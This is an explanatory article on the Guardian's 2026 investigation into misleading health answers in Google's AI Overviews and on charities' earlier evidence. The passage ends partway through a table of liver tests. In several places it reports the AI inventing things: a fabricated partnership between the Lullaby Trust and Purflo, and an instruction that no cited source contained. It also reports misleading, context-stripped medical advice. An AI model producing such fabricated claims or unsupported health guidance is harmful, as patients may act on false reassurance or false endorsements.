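# The Guardian's January 2026 investigation into health answers in Google AI Overviews

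## How Google's AI Overviews answer a health question

An AI Overview is a summary that Google shows above the ordinary results of many searches. Gemini, Google's language model, writes the text, which usually comes with links to web pages. Google brought the feature to all users in the United States in May 2024. Two years later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

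On 2 January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that AI Overviews had given people misleading answers about liver blood tests, cancer and mental health. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* that the newspaper ran health searches and showed the resulting summaries to charities and medical experts, several of whom judged them wrong or dangerous. Google disputed the findings and called the vast majority of its summaries factual and helpful. Both positions are easier to assess with some knowledge of how the summaries are produced and where errors can occur.

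### One question, step by step

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026. In one, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI built to test language models.

Google's systems first decide whether to show a summary at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), one should appear where it adds something to the ordinary results and the systems have high confidence in its quality. The company also tries to keep summaries off highly sensitive or dangerous topics. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google does not publish the list of topics or the level of confidence, so outsiders can only send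 in queries and count the summaries that appear. A mistake at this stage means a summary appears where there should be none. The bumped head is arguably such a case, because a good answer depends on the child's age, the height of the fall and how the child has behaved since, and the parent may have typed none of that.

Next, AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and the model then writes its answer with access to them. Without retrieval, a language model answers from patterns it learned in training. Google's guide for website owners also describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to extra searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the bumped head,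 the extra searches might cover the signs of concussion or when a child needs a hospital. Google selects the pages from its ordinary search index using its ordinary ranking systems.

Even so, the summaries often cite pages that are not at the top of the results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the summaries they collected did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. For the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues studied, the summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government health sites. Commercial pages can be accurate, but retrieval can also bring in poor sources. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (2026) found that AI Overviews on health, money and similar subjects cite AI-generated pages more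 often than human-written ones, even at equal search rank.

A page can also be accurate but written for readers in another country. American advice on head injuries gives 911 as the emergency number, but a parent in Britain needs 999, or 111 for the NHS advice line. The two countries also use different units for blood sugar and start screening programmes at different ages. In a list of links, readers can often tell where a page comes from by its address, but that clue is much easier to miss once Gemini has merged several pages into one paragraph. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a geographic bias in the sources of AI search engines.

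Gemini then writes a short summary. The median length was 67 words in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covered American searches on all subjects. Agnoli and colleagues, who used longer medical questions, got an average of 283. Gemini has to leave something out, and in medicine the part that looks unnecessary is often the condition attached to the advice. Suppose a hospital's page advises rest at home for a child who has not passed out, has not vomited repeatedly and is behaving normally. A summary that kept only "rest at home" would contain nothing that the hospital had not written, but it could falsely reassure a parent. Rewriting can also blur distinctions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the cited pages described a spacecraft that would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, but the summary described it as orbiting the Moon.

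Finally, the summary links to sources. Researchers use the term "grounding" for whether a cited page supports the statement that cites it. In the bumped-head example, Google's summary included an instruction to keep the child awake that did not appear in any of the cited pages.

Google says the model works from the pages it has retrieved. Agnoli and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations for the instruction. Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages, or the system may produce an answer first and then look for matching links. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct. They also found that 327 of the 3,481 summaries had no sources. These were more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though question length may explain part of the difference, since summaries without sources tended to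 answer longer questions.

In May 2026 Google announced that it would place more links beside the text they relate to, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This makes a sentence quicker to check but doesn't guarantee that the linked page supports it.

### Featured snippets and the standard for health pages

Google was putting answers at the top of the page well before it had Gemini. Its older feature, the featured snippet, shows a passage copied from a single web page above the other results. The passage may be wrong, or misleading out of context, but the reader can see which person or organisation published it. With a plain list of links, the reader has to choose a page, open it and find the answer, and comes across the conditions and warnings along the way. An AI Overview may contain sentences that exist nowhere else, so no single publisher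 has checked them or put its name to them.

Google has defended AI Overviews by comparing them with featured snippets, an older search feature. In 2024 it reported that the two were about equally accurate in its own tests, and it made the same comparison in its reply to the Guardian. The comparison does not account for how often each feature appears. When Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, 84% produced an AI Overview and 33% a featured snippet. At equal error rates, those queries would produce about two and a half wrong AI Overviews for every wrong snippet.

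Health results are also supposed to meet a stricter standard than most. Google classes health, money and a few other subjects as "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, on which bad information can do readers real harm. In ordinary search, Google applies the standard by favouring credible academic and government sites over commercial ones in its rankings. For AI Overviews, it promises "an even higher bar" for supporting information from reliable sources. It also says the summaries for many such queries will include a reminder to seek expert advice or verify the information.

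Google has not specified how high the bar is. It is also mainly a standard for sources, and a good source protects the reader against only some of the mistakes described above. For example, the hospital page on head injuries would meet any reasonable standard, but the summary could still omit its list of danger signs.

### Glue, rocks and two billion users

The first public trouble with AI Overviews came within days of the American launch in May 2024, when people shared absurd answers, mostly unrelated to medicine, on social media. Fortune (2024) reported that one summary recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. The glue advice came from a decade-old Reddit joke, according to 9to5Google, and the rock advice apparently came from the satirical newspaper the Onion.

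In its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google explained both errors as failures of retrieval more than of invention. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, so there was almost no serious writing on the subject, a gap Google calls a data void. A geological software firm had also reposted the satire on its website, and the summary faithfully reproduced it and linked to the firm's page. Google conceded that its system had misread the language of a page in a small number of cases. It also warned of faked screenshots, including some of supposed answers on depression and on smoking in pregnancy that it said had never appeared.

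Google responded mostly with restrictions. It limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query where they had not proved helpful. For health, it announced "additional triggering refinements" without saying which searches these affected. It also reported finding a breach of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content. It is not an error rate, because a summary can be medically incomplete without breaking any of these policies.

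AI Overviews appeared much less often for a while, then grew quickly again. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* reported 2 billion monthly users across 200 countries by July 2025, up from 1.5 billion in May. On the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational form of search, in a single search experience.

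### How often health searches get a summary, and who checks it

The share of health searches that return an AI Overview varies widely between studies. The lowest recent figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 26.6% of those about health, against 13.7% across all subjects. Their sample included only 278 health queries, 74 of which returned summaries, and trending searches are often names or short phrases from the news. The marketing-data firm Ahrefs, in an analysis of 146 million results pages cited by Search Engine Journal, found summaries for 44.1% of medical queries in the "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) group, more than double its overall rate. The rate was 84% for pregnancy and baby care. Agnoli and colleagues recorded the highest rate, 96.4%, for HealthBench questions, half of which were longer than about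 30 words.

Most of this spread probably reflects how people phrase their searches. Xu and colleagues got summaries for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of the others, and longer searches also produced summaries more often. Someone who types out a whole question is therefore far more likely to get a summary than someone who enters the name of a disease. The audits all found that a sizeable share of what the summaries say is incomplete or poorly supported, though their estimates of that share vary widely.

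Few readers click through to the sources. The best-known figures come from 900 American adults who let Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. On results pages with an AI summary, they clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26% of visits, compared with 16%). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that the differences in clicking and in ending the session remained after accounting for the form and length of the query and each user's habits.

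These numbers have limitations. The researchers re-ran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they could not be certain what each person had seen in March. They counted only the first three cited links. The searches covered all subjects, not just health, and someone frightened about a symptom may well check more carefully than the average searcher.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* found that clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared, while people were no more satisfied with their search. PPC Land reported that the 1,065 participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, and that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%.

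Google prefers to report total clicks, and Pichai said in July 2026 that its AI search features were sending billions of them to websites every week. People could still be checking sources rarely, because even a small fraction of the searches made by 2.5 billion people is a huge number of clicks.

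## What health charities had found by May 2025

British health charities were collecting faulty AI Overviews well before the Guardian published its investigation. In March 2025, Marie Curie, an end-of-life care charity, and the Patient Information Forum (PIF), the UK membership body for people who produce health information, hosted an online roundtable about the summaries. Seventy organisations took part, including NHS bodies and many national charities. The roundtable led to PIF's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, an 18-page report that the two hosts compiled with Macmillan Cancer Support in May 2025.

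Eleven organisations supplied examples for the report's appendix. It includes several of the answers that later made the news: a list of normal values for liver blood tests, advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food, and the responses on psychosis and eating disorders that worried the mental health charity Mind. It does not include the answer on vaginal cancer, which came from the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity that endorsed the report without contributing an example.

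On 29 January 2026, after the newspaper coverage, British Liver Trust (2026) announced that the report was available to the public "for the first time". The evidence for the report's date therefore comes largely from the charities themselves. *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*, a Patient Information Forum article from late 2025, gives the date some support because it already describes the roundtable and the report.

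### Missing context, American sources and changing answers

Many of the complaints were about what the summaries left out. Someone who asks what causes MASLD, a common form of fatty liver disease, may get an accurate list of causes but no link to help for people worried they have it. A charity's own page usually has that help close by. This matters because the NHS directs only about one in ten people to a patient support group. Most find one by searching, and a reader who stops at the summary may never learn that the group exists.

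The charities also complained repeatedly that Google favoured American sources. Melanoma Focus publishes the UK guidelines on uveal melanoma, a rare cancer of the eye. When the charity searched for the disease, the AI Overview linked to a 2016 journal article, Wikipedia and an American organisation. In the British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines*, Sophie Randall, PIF's director, advised people to add "UK" to their searches. That may well help, but only people who already know the answer could come from another country.

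Another complaint was that repeating a search in the same words almost never produced the same answer. According to the Patient Information Forum, the Eve Appeal also got different responses, drawn from different sources, when it repeated a search. A patient may therefore be unable to find last week's advice again or show it to a doctor. Errors are also hard to follow up, because a wrong answer that has disappeared may come back on the next search.

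### An invented partnership

One AI Overview stated that the Lullaby Trust, which works to prevent sudden infant death, had collaborated with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with Purflo. It could not find the claim on either organisation's website or anywhere else online, and concluded that the AI had made it up.

The mistake amounted to a false safety endorsement. The Lullaby Trust's *Baby sleeping products* recommends a firm, flat mattress with no raised or cushioned areas. It advises against soft-sided pods and nests because soft material can block a baby's breathing if their face presses against it. According to the May 2025 report, Purflo sells products that do not fit this advice. But a parent who saw the two names together would reasonably assume that the charity had approved the bed.

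Nobody has established where the claim came from. A 2023 exchange on the website of Red Nose, an Australian charity in the same field, may have contributed. A parent asked about Purflo's baby bed, and the reply quoted the Lullaby Trust's guidance on pods and nests. A model given that page could have inferred a partnership between Purflo and the Lullaby Trust because both were mentioned, though there is no evidence that Google retrieved it.

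### Two kinds of multiple sclerosis in the wrong order

The MS Society found a summary with a basic error about multiple sclerosis (MS), a lifelong condition of the brain and spinal cord. It presented primary and secondary progressive MS as successive stages of the disease. They are separate diagnoses, although their names can sound like a sequence.

In primary progressive MS, symptoms worsen gradually from the outset. It accounts for 10 to 15 of every 100 MS diagnoses, according to MS Trust's *Primary progressive MS*. Secondary progressive MS develops from relapsing remitting MS, typically 10 to 25 years after the first diagnosis, according to MS Trust's *Secondary progressive MS*. It is called "secondary" because it follows that relapsing phase.

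Treatment also differs. Ocrelizumab is the only drug that can change the course of primary progressive MS, and only some patients qualify for it. Some patients with secondary progressive MS can take a different drug, siponimod. The MS Society worried that people who trusted the summary would pursue the wrong treatment or give up on treatment. The second worry is realistic because many people with progressive MS already wrongly believe that no treatment is available for them.

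The charity published a web page on the specific question, and the AI Overview then gave the correct answer. The charity said it had "retrained" the result, but Google probably didn't need to retrain anything, since retrieval can pick up a new page as soon as Google has indexed it. The answers vary anyway, so one correct result doesn't prove that the page made the difference, but the page is the most likely explanation.

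Writing a page to correct a wrong answer is a poor general remedy. The MS Society had caught the error by chance, and pointed out that charities short of money and staff cannot keep finding and correcting Google's mistakes. They would have to guess which questions people ask, check the answers repeatedly and write a page for each wrong one.

### Migraine drugs and skin reactions

The Migraine Trust searched for migraine treatments and got medicines not available in the UK, along with American brand names for some that were. Gepants, a newer group of migraine drugs, show how both problems arise. They block the effects of CGRP, a chemical involved in migraine attacks. The Migraine Trust's *CGRP Medication Factsheet* (2024) lists four: ubrogepant, atogepant, rimegepant and zavegepant. The Migraine Trust's *CGRP medication factsheet* (2025) lists only atogepant (Aquipta) and rimegepant (Vydura)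 as approved for NHS use.

American patients know the same two drugs as Qulipta and Nurtec ODT, according to pharmaphorum's *AbbVie's migraine drug cleared for migraine attacks on NHS*. A British patient who reads about Qulipta could easily miss that it is the Aquipta their doctor suggested. Another might ask for Ubrelvy, the American brand of ubrogepant, and find that the NHS does not offer it. Neither mistake is likely to do much physical harm, because a doctor has to prescribe these drugs, but either could waste an appointment the patient waited months for.

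The charity also objected to an answer that seemed to promote ginger as a migraine treatment. The trials behind it were small, old and unreliable, and the charity said there had never been enough evidence to recommend ginger. Readers can buy ginger without a prescription, so this answer may have had more practical effect than the drug names.

Radiotherapy UK's example was an AI Overview that described the skin reaction to radiotherapy as "redness". The reaction tends to look red on white skin, but on brown or black skin it may show as darkening instead, and UK consent forms now describe reactions on all skin tones. A patient with dark skin who was watching for redness could miss a reaction. Checking the summary against its sources might well not have revealed the problem, since many medical pages use the same word.

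### Fewer visitors, and some fewer calls

About half of the organisations at the roundtable reported a fall in web traffic, and 70% of those, or roughly a third of all attending, blamed AI Overviews. Around 10% reported fewer calls to their helplines.

PIF surveyed its members from August to October 2025 and found a similar pattern. Of the 62 organisations that replied, more than six in ten had lost website visits, most commonly between 11% and 25%. One in ten said the loss was affecting their income, but more than six in ten had noticed no fall in demand for their services.

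All of this is self-reported, and websites lose visitors for many reasons. The best support for the charities' explanation is Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results. Its participants were Americans searching on all sorts of topics, so the size of the effect may differ for British health searches. *How AI is reshaping search for health charities*, by Mackereth and Foong, reports a similar pattern at ten British health charities, whose pages appeared in more search results but drew fewer clicks after AI Overviews reached the UK in August 2024. Mackereth and Foong work for an agency that sells search advice to charities, and their comparison has no control group.

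A year later, Blood Cancer UK gave more detailed numbers to the trade publication Press Gazette. Views of its leukaemia page had fallen by 53% and those of its lymphoma page by 28%, while views of its general information hub had held fairly steady (McPhee, 2026, *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*). Losses concentrated on narrow factual pages would be expected if Google was answering those questions itself.

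The effects were milder for some charities. PPC Land (2026), describing the same figures, reported that the Brain Tumour Charity had lost about 27% of its traffic while donations stayed fairly constant. Save the Children doubted that anyone could separate the effect of AI from other changes in search. Charity Times' *AI's impact on charities' web traffic revealed* cites a study of 800 organisations across 16 sectors, in which charities' average monthly growth in search traffic slowed only from 15% to 12.5%. The study did not separate health charities from other charities, so it can't rule out heavy losses among them.

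Whether a lost visit harms anyone depends on the answer the person got instead. A manager at the Mental Health Foundation told Press Gazette that it was still a good outcome if someone found trusted information that helped them without visiting the charity's site.

### How much weight the examples can bear

The people who collected these examples produce information on the diseases involved, and spotted mistakes that a general reader would almost certainly miss. They also kept screenshots, which matters because the answer may change within an hour. In most cases an outsider can check the medical point against published guidance instead of relying on the charity.

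The examples cannot show how often AI Overviews are wrong, because the charities picked them for being wrong and nobody counted the good answers. PIF's survey cannot show this either. The British Liver Trust reports that 49% of members had seen inaccuracies on their own subject, but a charity that had seen one bad answer all year counts the same as one that saw them daily. Nearly one in ten, about six organisations, had evidence that misinformation had affected the people they serve.

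The cases also vary in seriousness. Sarcoma UK objected to a summary suggesting that an injury might promote sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, for which it says there is no clinical evidence. A patient might act on that false belief or feel guilty because of it. Lyme Disease Action tested Google with its own question, whether antimicrobial resistance is a factor in Lyme disease, and Google answered yes. The charity says there is no evidence that the bacteria responsible can become resistant, so the answer was wrong, but few patients would have seen it. Bupa, a private healthcare company, complained that Google had cited a dental website which had copied a Bupa article on vaping. That complaint was about credit, since readers got the same information either way.

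Organisations that were losing visitors had a reason to want the summaries gone, and PIF stood to gain from one of the report's proposals, a scheme for verifying trusted publishers. PIF already runs such a scheme, the PIF TICK, which had certified 150 organisations. YouTube, which Google owns, uses it as a basis for choosing health videos to promote. These interests are a good reason to be careful with the traffic figures and the choice of remedy, but they don't affect medical facts, such as whether secondary progressive MS follows primary progressive MS.

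### What the charities asked for, and Google's silence

The report's first request was the most drastic. The charities wanted Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the problems of accuracy and safety. Their other requests assumed that the summaries would stay:

- a UK framework for verifying trusted health information, with priority for verified British sources
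- NHS-approved content for critical health queries
- explicit warnings that the summaries may be inaccurate and are not authoritative advice
- clearly visible context, sources of support and directions for finding a health professional

They also asked whether Google could recognise an emergency and direct the person to NHS 111 or a helpline, and whether it would offer an obvious way to turn the summaries off. More than 60 organisations endorsed the report. The call for suspension was not repeated in the list of demands that the British Liver Trust published in January 2026, or in the open letter to the government described in Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* in November 2026.

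PIF shared the report with Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and with Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also presented the report to Google. PIF's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* dates that presentation to July 2025, while Randall (2026), *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*, dates it to May 2025. On either date, Google had the examples at least five months before the Guardian published.

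In their public accounts, the charities mention no reply from Google in 2025. According to the report, Google had called better localisation "a target for change", but it must have said so before the report was finished. Randall wrote that Google removed potentially dangerous content only after the newspaper's investigation. This is one side's account, and Google may have made unannounced changes, but no public evidence of any has emerged.

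PIF and its partners then supported the Guardian's investigation, which Randall describes as based on their evidence. The newspaper's findings therefore do not independently confirm the charities' report.

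## What the Guardian reported on 2 January 2026 and how Google replied

The Guardian showed the AI Overviews from its health searches to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Other outlets' reports name six people who responded, four of whom judged answers on the subject their own organisation works on. The table gives their verdicts as reported in Search Engine Journal and Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

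| Search and answer | Who judged it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer and diet: avoid high-fat foods | Anna Jewell, Pancreatic Cancer UK | "Completely incorrect" and possibly "really dangerous" |
| "What is the normal range for liver blood tests": a list of numbers with little context | Pamela Healy, British Liver Trust | "Alarming", because people with serious liver disease might skip follow-up appointments |
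| Vaginal cancer symptoms and tests: a Pap test listed as a test for the disease | Athena Lamnisos, the Eve Appeal | "Completely wrong information" |
| Psychosis and eating disorders: several summaries | Stephen Buckley, Mind | "Very dangerous advice" in some of them |

The outlets did not report the exact wording of the searches on pancreatic cancer or mental health, and the wording could have affected the answers. Someone who types "foods to avoid with pancreatic cancer" is asking for the kind of list that worried Jewell, while an open question about diet is easier to answer well.

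Buckley's verdict is the hardest to check because it covers an unspecified group of summaries. In the May 2025 report from the Patient Information Forum and its partners, Mind had called Google's information on psychosis "broadly correct" but objected to the websites Google recommended. Mind's more serious complaints were about diets and phrases that a person might type during a psychotic episode.

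The other two people commented on the findings as a whole. Sophie Randall, director of the Patient Information Forum, said they showed that AI Overviews could put inaccurate health information at the top of search results. Stephanie Parker, director of digital at Marie Curie, said people go online "in moments of worry and crisis", according to Tangermann's *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*.

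All six worked for organisations that had compiled or endorsed the May 2025 report, and three of the four examples were already in it, so the Guardian's main contribution may have been evidence that the errors had persisted. The outlets do not give the dates of the searches, but if the newspaper got the same advice on pancreatic cancer from new searches in late 2025, the error had persisted for at least six months after the charities recorded it. Google removed some of the liver summaries later in January, which suggests that at least those were still appearing.

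### The same search, a different answer

The Guardian also found, as the charities had, that the same search could return different summaries at different times. Summaries can change because web pages and their rankings change, or because Gemini generates a different set of related searches. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same pages can produce different summaries. An outsider can't tell which of these caused two answers to conflict.

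This makes a reported error hard to check. If a false statement appears in one out of every five runs of a search, someone who searches once has an 80% chance of missing it, and would need 14 searches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A correct answer the next day is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has gone, although a screenshot of a wrong answer is good evidence that Google served it.

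For the Tom's Guide article *'We work to make broad improvements'*, a journalist repeated two of the searches in January. The liver question produced no AI Overview. The vaginal cancer question still did, but the summary now made the proper distinction about Pap tests. Google may have corrected the summary, or the journalist may have got one of the better versions.

The news coverage could have changed the answers for anyone who repeated the Guardian's searches after 2 January, because AI Overviews had evidently picked up the new reporting. When Tangermann asked Google whether to trust AI Overviews for health advice, the AI Overview cited the newspaper's investigation.

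In 2024, when faked screenshots of AI Overviews were circulating, Google encouraged people to "do a search themselves to check". That works for a page that stays the same, but when someone can't reproduce an AI Overview, it could mean that the screenshot is fake, that Google has fixed the error, or that the answer varies.

Variation in the answers can also make Google look worse than it is. If 5% of the answers to a question contain an error, a tester who searches ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. Reporting only the faulty answer would be accurate but would mislead readers about what most people see. The outlets do not say how many times the Guardian ran each search or how many acceptable answers it got.

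Google's records could presumably answer many of these questions, but outsiders cannot see them. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem with AI health advice, since no record of a harmful answer exists outside the platform that produced it. They propose giving users a legal right to retrieve their own health exchanges with AI systems.

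### Google's first reply

Google disputed the investigation in a statement to the Guardian that other outlets also quoted. A spokesperson said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as the company could judge, the summaries cited reputable sources and advised people to consult an expert. Google said it invested significantly in the quality of AI Overviews, particularly on health, and was continuously improving it. The company said the "vast majority" of the summaries were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with other search features, including featured snippets. It said it would act under its policies when a summary misrepresented a web page or missed context.

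The point about screenshots is fair. Google often shows only the first part of an AI Overview until the reader expands it, so a picture of the top could leave out warnings and links further down. This matters most for the liver answer, where the main complaint was missing context, and less for the Pap test, where the problem was an item on the list itself. But many readers never expand the summary, so they may see no more than an incomplete screenshot would show.

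Google did not call these screenshots fake, though it had called many of the 2024 ones fake, so there seems to be no dispute that it served the answers. The outlets do not report that Google supplied complete versions, which would have been the simplest way to show that the missing parts changed the meaning.

By mid-January Google was going further, saying its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). It was still telling Tom's Guide that the examples were partial and that their full context was hard to assess. The two statements are compatible, but the second weakens the first, since the clinicians were presumably looking at the same partial examples. "Many instances" also leaves an unknown number in which the clinicians may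 have agreed with the charities.

#### Reputable sources and expert advice

Good sources make some errors less likely, such as advice to put glue in pizza sauce. Google told Tom's Guide that the pancreatic cancer summary cited Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cited Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Google said its clinicians had checked the examples against the US National Academy of Medicine's framework for credible sources.

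A check of that kind assesses the publisher, but Gemini can still misstate what the publisher wrote. Petrova (2026) reported on an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims (*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). A summary that matches its sources can also be wrong for the person reading it. The liver answer in the charities' 2025 report cited three American sources and one Indian source, and the British Liver Trust objected that both countries use different standards from the UK.

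People also disagree about which sources are reputable. Mind's contribution to the 2025 report described WebMD, which AI Overviews cite often, as untrustworthy.

On the pancreatic cancer answer, Google added that the role of fatty food was "nuanced" and depended on the patient, and that the summary went into detail about different types of fat. This is more useful than a list of reputable sources because it addresses the advice itself, but readers would need the missing text to judge whether the summary conveyed that nuance. Jewell objected that it told people with the disease to avoid foods that many of them need.

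The recommendation to seek expert advice would help someone who had not yet thought of seeing a doctor. It does less for the person the British Liver Trust was worried about, who has already had a blood test and is deciding whether the follow-up appointment is necessary. If the numbers on the screen make the results look normal, a general reminder to consult a professional is easy to ignore. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's director of communications and policy, said the summaries failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. That warning would have done much more to prevent false reassurance.

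#### The "vast majority" and the comparison with snippets

Google's claim that the vast majority of its summaries are accurate could be true even if every summary the Guardian cited was wrong. The company gave no percentage and did not explain how it decides that a summary is accurate, so outsiders cannot test the claim. If each of the 2 billion people using AI Overviews in mid-2025 saw one health summary a month and 99% of those summaries were accurate, 20 million people would still see an inaccurate one every month. A percentage also would not show how serious the errors were, because a wrong date in the history of aspirin and a wrong aspirin dose would each count as one error.

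The comparison with featured snippets is more specific, but Google has not published the numbers behind it. When Google first made the claim in 2024, it gave no accuracy rate for either feature and no separate health results. In its 2026 reply, as the outlets reported it, Google did not mention newer tests. Equal accuracy would also be reassuring only if snippets were reliable on health. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because Hu and colleagues found in their audit of pregnancy and baby care searches that snippets often linked to commercial sources.

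Google promised to act under its policies, which lets it decide which errors count. In 2024 the company said it preferred changes that help broad sets of queries to fixing queries one by one. This approach makes sense for a system that answers billions of questions, but it gives a charity no way to find out whether Google has accepted a particular complaint. Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals.

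None of the outlets quotes a response from Google to the finding that the answers kept changing. This gap is significant because Google's other arguments are about what a summary contained, which may change within an hour.

### What the investigation can establish

The investigation's handful of examples is good evidence that Google served these answers and that people who work with the patients concerned thought some of them dangerous. It is also enough to show that Google's extra protections for health searches let through some seriously disputed answers, including one to a question as common as the normal range for a blood test.

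Like the charities' report, the Guardian's investigation can't provide an error rate. The charities had already found problems with several of these topics, so the searches were more likely than average to turn up mistakes. Search Engine Journal reported that several reviewers found misleading or incorrect guidance, but didn't say how many summaries they saw.

The reviewers' method also has weaknesses. They knew they were looking at AI answers for a critical news story, and their organisations were already campaigning on the issue. The named reviewers were charity executives and information specialists, and nothing in the coverage suggests that several clinicians scored each answer independently. Google's clinicians had the opposite interest, and the company did not release their names or individual verdicts. Since both groups had a stake in the outcome, the best way to settle the disagreement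 is to check each answer against medical guidance, which is possible for most of the examples.

The investigation also didn't compare AI Overviews with what people might otherwise use, such as a featured snippet, a poor website or a chatbot. To find out whether the summaries leave people worse informed, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same question and show the summary to only one group.

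### No documented case of harm

Searches of the news and of PubMed, an index of medical papers, found no documented case of a person injured by following an AI Overview. The closest evidence is the Patient Information Forum's 2025 survey, in which about six organisations had evidence that misinformation had affected the people they serve. Those effects could range from needless worry to a missed treatment.

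*Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the harm as "realized and ongoing" in an explanation written by an AI system. The explanation names no injured person, and the only support it gives is that experts warned of what could happen. The OECD notes that the monitor does not represent its official views.

Better-documented cases involve chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what ChatGPT had told him. A lawsuit covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* makes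 a similar allegation, which a court would still have to test. These cases show that people act on AI health advice, but they are weaker evidence about AI Overviews, since a chatbot can discuss someone's plans at length and an AI Overview usually answers a single search.

A survey in Saudi Arabia also provides some evidence of the kind of harm the British Liver Trust feared. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that 22.3% of participants said they had postponed a visit to a doctor because a generative AI tool had reassured them. Slightly more, 25.3%, said they had sought care because a tool recommended it. The survey covered AI tools in general and relied on people's own accounts. Postponing a visit is also harmless if the reassurance was correct, so 22.3% is not the share of participants who were harmed.

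*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a literature review, found that most studies measure the quality of AI answers and that direct evidence of delayed treatment, complications or deaths is lacking.

That absence is only weak evidence that AI Overviews are harmless, because the most likely injuries would be very hard to trace. Liver disease can develop for years without symptoms, so a person who skipped an appointment might fall ill long after forgetting the search. Pancreatic cancer itself causes weight loss, so it would be hard to tell whether a patient lost weight from eating too little fat. Doctors may also have no reason to suspect an AI answer. In the Saudi survey, two-thirds of those who answered a question about their doctor's view of AI had never told a health professional they used it.

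## Why one list of normal liver test values can mislead

The search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced an AI Overview containing a list of numbers. Google withdrew the overview in January 2026. The British Liver Trust had noticed the problem in early 2025 and analysed the summary for the Patient Information Forum's report that May. British GPs often order these tests, and the charity knew from patients that the results tend to arrive without an explanation, so people look for one online.

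The charity judged the list accurate only for adult men. The list made no allowance for sex, age or ethnicity. The charity said the figures could differ from British norms by up to a factor of 10 because the list's sources were American and Indian. It also warned that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and that 20% of people with abnormal results have completely healthy livers. The medical literature supports most of this analysis, but neither number is well supported.

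### What the six tests measure

Most lists of liver blood tests include four enzymes (ALT, AST, ALP and GGT), a waste product called bilirubin and a protein called albumin. The table follows the main British guideline, *Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests* (Newsome, Cramb and colleagues, 2017).

| Test | What it measures | Other causes of an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| ALT (alanine aminotransferase) | An enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are injured or die | Few, since other tissues contain little of it |
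| AST (aspartate aminotransferase) | A similar enzyme, also plentiful in muscle | Heart attack, inflamed muscle |
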